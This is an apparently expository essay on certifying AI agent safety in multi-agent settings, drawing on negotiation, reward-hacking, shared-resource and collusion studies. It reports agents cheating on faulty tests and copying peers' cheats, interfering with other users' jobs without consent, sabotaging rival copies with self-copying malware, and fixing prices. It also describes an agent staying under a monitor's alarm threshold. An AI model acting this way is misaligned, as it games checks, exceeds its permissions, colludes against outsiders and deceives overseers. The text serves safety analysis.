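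How much an agent loses may depend more on its own policy than on who is asking. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, ran 1,049 negotiations among 15 agents. One agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible, while the other tried to raise money for a cause. The holder's identity explained 47% of the variation in the amount transferred, and the requester's explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. Holders that refused the first request tended to lose least.

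This is encouraging for anyone certifying a holder, because the designer controls the holder, which matters more than the requester. But the tournament's requesters hadn't trained against a particular holder, so it may have missed weaknesses that such training would find. Similarly, a tournament among ordinary Go players would suggest that KataGo's own strength decides its games, without revealing the ring attack.

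In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each had an AI agent buy and sell their belongings for real money in an office market. The agents made 186 deals. In parallel versions of the market, about half the people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the rest had Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. People rated deals by the two models as equally fair, so a company that investigates exploitation only after complaints might take a long time to discover it. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

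In other experiments, agents were less skilled at exploitation. The agents in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) worked out what the other side wanted but made concessions without getting much in return. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that a more capable model doesn't necessarily win more for the buyer it represents. In a large competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), warmth helped agents succeed. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o offered more than they asked for, while simpler agents that calculated probabilities took the most value.

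These results describe general-purpose models, and training can change them. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a buyer specifically to bargain, and against an insulting seller it secured more than three times as much value as the most capable general models.

### Many copies of one model

When every agent runs the same model, they can all fail at once, even if each one rarely fails. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots each have a 0.1% chance per day of blocking a different junction. If they fail independently, an average of one junction is blocked each day. If they all fail in the same situation, they block all 1,000 junctions on one day in 1,000 and none on the other days. Each robot satisfies the same chance constraint in both cases, but in the second case an ambulance may have no way around the blocked junctions.

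Copies behave alike when their circumstances are similar. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents named a branch of their code "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents that shared a computer system with limited capacity all began asking for their turn up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Agents in ordinary use will have more varied instructions and histories, which should make them behave less alike.

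Deliberately giving agents slightly different inputs can help a group complete more tasks. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that saw the same record and had to choose between two options. With one model, groups completed 6.00 tasks on average. The average fell to 5.12 when every agent in a group also got the same number, and rose to 7.25 when each agent got a different number. Another model made the same choice in every condition, so varying the inputs doesn't help with every model.

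### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when agents can see one another's work. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, most of them running one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code failed it. An agent could honestly accept the failure or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass, which the instructions forbade.

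When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied between models.

| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
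| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is much higher than 7% because of one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

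Catching a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. A chat warning from an honest agent worked better if it came early. With such a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed the cheat without a label, and 82% cheated when the record showed it as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating didn't always persist.

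In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other work. The results still show that testing an agent alone can be very misleading about how it behaves in a group. The software was identical in both cases, so a certificate that lists only the software version would not have captured the difference. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes real incidents in which agents passed working attack methods to one another and cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. It recommends that monitoring systems run a different model from the agents they monitor.

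### Sharing a resource without any hostility

Agents can also do harm without cheating or trying to exploit anyone. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator that served all the users with teams in which each user had their own agent. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, usually 20 times each. The users competed for a computing budget, a place in a queue of software changes, appointments at a full clinic, or a say in a group order or booking.

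The table shows results for two models when the agents could send one another messages. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible value. The third row covers scenarios where the details arrived over several calls, and gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
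|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue of software changes | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic appointments | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |

In the contest for computing resources, many agents never acted. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Agents from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so judging agents by the group's total output would reward interference.

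In the group orders, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. In at least 94% of cases, a message about the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it before ordering in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams met the request in 73% of these cases, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without the block.

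A single agent could have handled any one of these requests, so testing each agent alone would not have given an estimate of how often the group would fail.

### When an update changes everyone

In an earlier example, pedestrians took a year to learn that a car always brakes, and the share who stepped out at a short gap rose from 2% to 20%. Suppose that the other road users are driverless cars which pull out at a junction, and that the certified car again fails to stop for 2% of those that do so at a short gap. An update could move another company's cars from 2% to 20% in one night. If that company supplies a share m of the traffic, the overall share of short gaps becomes

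2% + 18% × m.

The car exceeds its 0.1% limit when this passes 5%, so one update is enough to break the limit if the company's vehicles make up more than a sixth of the traffic.

Changes of this size occur in language models. Sadab and colleagues trained a small model on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant persuades someone, as a company might do to build a sales agent. Before this training, the model gave away 12% of its $100 when it held the money in negotiations, and afterwards it gave away 84%. The training conversations contained almost no refusals, but nothing in them was adversarial. A test of whether the model refuses harmful requests wouldn't have detected the change, since none of the requests in the negotiations was harmful. Training another model on the behaviour of two holders that never lost cut its losses from 95% to 1%.

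Anthropic found large differences between successive versions of its models. It had three copies of a model work on the same program, each told to convert it into a different language and unaware of the others. The copies assumed they were being sabotaged and began to sabotage one another, sometimes with self-copying malware. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, a newer model, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never settled. The newer model did better, but greater capability didn't guarantee this improvement. In some runs, Mythos-class agents locked out their rivals before making peace.

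Model updates also limit statistical guarantees. Three thousand encounters with one version of a model are a large sample of that version's behaviour, but for predicting later versions they count as a single observation. If the makers have tested against 12 versions and treat the next as exchangeable with them, there is up to a one in 13 chance that it will be the most dangerous yet. Conformal prediction requires 999 earlier versions to produce a region that covers the next one with 99.9% probability. Collecting that many would take 83 years at one release a month. Exchangeability is also doubtful, because developers change their models on purpose.

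### Guaranteed safe AI

One proposal is to replace tests with proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, defines a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee produced from three components:

1. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings.
2. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
3. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

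For the car, the specification could be the familiar 0.1% limit, and the world model would cover brakes, tyres, sensors and everyone nearby. The proposal requires the world model to include all future effects that matter for safety, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. In principle, this already covers the reactions of other agents, but those reactions are difficult to write down.

If the world model contains only one model of how other agents respond, the proof no longer holds when they behave differently. The definition also allows a set of world models, with or without a probability for each. A set that includes everything a hostile agent could physically do gives a worst-case guarantee, but the car may then be unable to drive past anyone. Assigning probabilities to the models lets the car move, but someone has to decide how likely new software is to behave in a way nobody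 has seen.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because mistakes in what the system observes, remembers or learns from feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions. An adversary can make this worse by looking for the few situations in which an otherwise accurate model is wrong. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that each defence against attacks on AI models tends to address a known attack, while an attacker needs only one undefended route. Attackers can also use the assumptions listed in a published proof to decide where to look for weaknesses.

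That list of assumptions is also the main advantage of a proof over a test record, because regulators can dispute each assumption and the car can check some of them while it drives. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents keep learning a world model in a form that a verifier can analyse, so that they can detect and correct departures from the model. This is a research plan, and nobody has shown that it works against agents that adapt to the corrections.

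### What a defensible claim would state

A claim that a car is "99.9% safe" can't be checked unless its makers say which other agents they have in mind. A more useful claim for the car at the junction might have these parts:

| Part of the claim | What the makers might state |
|---|---|
| Population | Human drivers in one city, and driverless cars from three named companies running listed software versions |
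| Responses allowed | Others may know the car's policy and choose when to pull out, but don't coordinate or block the road |
| Detection | The makers stop the cars if 40 of any 1,000 encounters involve a short gap, or if there are more than two collisions |
| Lapse | On any alarm, on any update by the three companies, and after six months |

The population is easiest to specify when one organisation controls all the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes this case from agents run by several organisations under agreed rules, and from agents on public infrastructure with no central authority. A single operator can retest before every update, and agreed rules can require companies to announce updates. Without a central authority or agreed rules, nobody has to announce updates, so a claim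 that depends on listed versions may be out of date without its makers knowing. Vaid's results suggest also listing what the agents can see of one another.

A guarantee that specifies how other agents may respond should also specify how hard they may search for harmful responses. For instance, the makers of driving software could state that an adversary with a copy of the software and a tenth of the computing used to train it found no way to cause a crash in more than 0.1% of encounters. Unlike rules that assign responsibility to each driver, this claim covers all harm, whoever is to blame.

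A monitor can detect a change in behavior sooner by counting warning signs, such as short gaps, than by counting collisions. In a batch of 1,000 encounters, about 20 normally involve a short gap, and the probability of 40 or more by chance is below 1 in 10,000. If the share jumps to 20%, an alarm set at 40 short gaps goes off after about 200 encounters. The expected number of collisions by then is 0.8, so there may not have been any.

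An agent that knows about the alarm can stay below its threshold. Suppose it adds only 19 short gaps per 1,000 encounters but picks situations in which the car fails half the time. The total stays at about 39, but the risk rises to about 1%, ten times the limit. The claim needs the second trigger because the makers would see roughly ten collisions. By then people would already have been hurt, so the claim also depends on what the cars do after an alarm and whether that response is safe. An adversary that would rather stop the fleet than crash it could set off the alarm on purpose.

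### Why AI agents might be easier to certify than people

If its developer agrees, an AI agent can be copied and the copy tested 10,000 times, which is impossible with a pedestrian. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) points out that AI negotiators can keep the same manner however the other side behaves, and that a hostile encounter does not affect the next one, whereas people get tired and carry grudges. This advantage holds only for agents that start afresh each time. Vaid's agents changed their behaviour according to what was in a shared file, and 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%, close to the 32% for conversations that began with an empty record.

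Developers can also correct an agent once they know what is wrong. Paliskara and colleagues gave clinic agents clearer instructions about booking urgent patients, and success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Piche and colleagues used a training method that accounts for how an agent's actions affect what others learn. The resulting agents cooperated, punished greed, and withstood an opponent that was training against them. Some risks can be predicted before release. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that whether more sophisticated agents overload a shared resource depends on the ratio of the resource's capacity to the number of agents.

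Agreements could help most where several equilibria exist. Two driverless cars that arrive at a junction together could each draw a random number from 1 to 1,000 and exchange numbers by radio, and the car with the higher number would go first. They would tie once in 1,000 draws on average, and would then draw again. To prevent lying, each car could first send its number in a sealed form that it can't change later. Pedestrians and human drivers can't do this, so they rely on eye contact and custom.

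Language models can also write their own agreements. *CoopEval* (2026) had them propose contracts for games in which players normally do better by acting selfishly. Under these contracts, cooperating would have been at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did, in 94% of cases in one game and 81% in another. In a game about trust, most models achieved this only 50–67% of the time. These figures cover only the contracts' terms, and on the road someone would also have to identify the cars, record what they did and collect the penalties.

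AI systems' ability to agree with each other can disadvantage everyone outside the agreement. Anthropic put three to eight competing AI sellers in a simulated market. When the sellers could talk privately, they fixed minimum prices by the third round. Without a private channel, they still matched prices to the penny through the public listings. Driverless cars from different companies could likewise settle on a way of sharing junctions that suits them and leaves human drivers waiting.

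An average over all encounters could hide a similar problem with safety. Suppose 90% of a car's encounters are with other cars that follow the protocol and never lead to a collision, and the other 10% are with people. The car then meets an overall limit of 0.1% even if it hits someone in 1% of its encounters with people. A claim about a mixed population therefore needs a separate limit for the encounters that no protocol covers.
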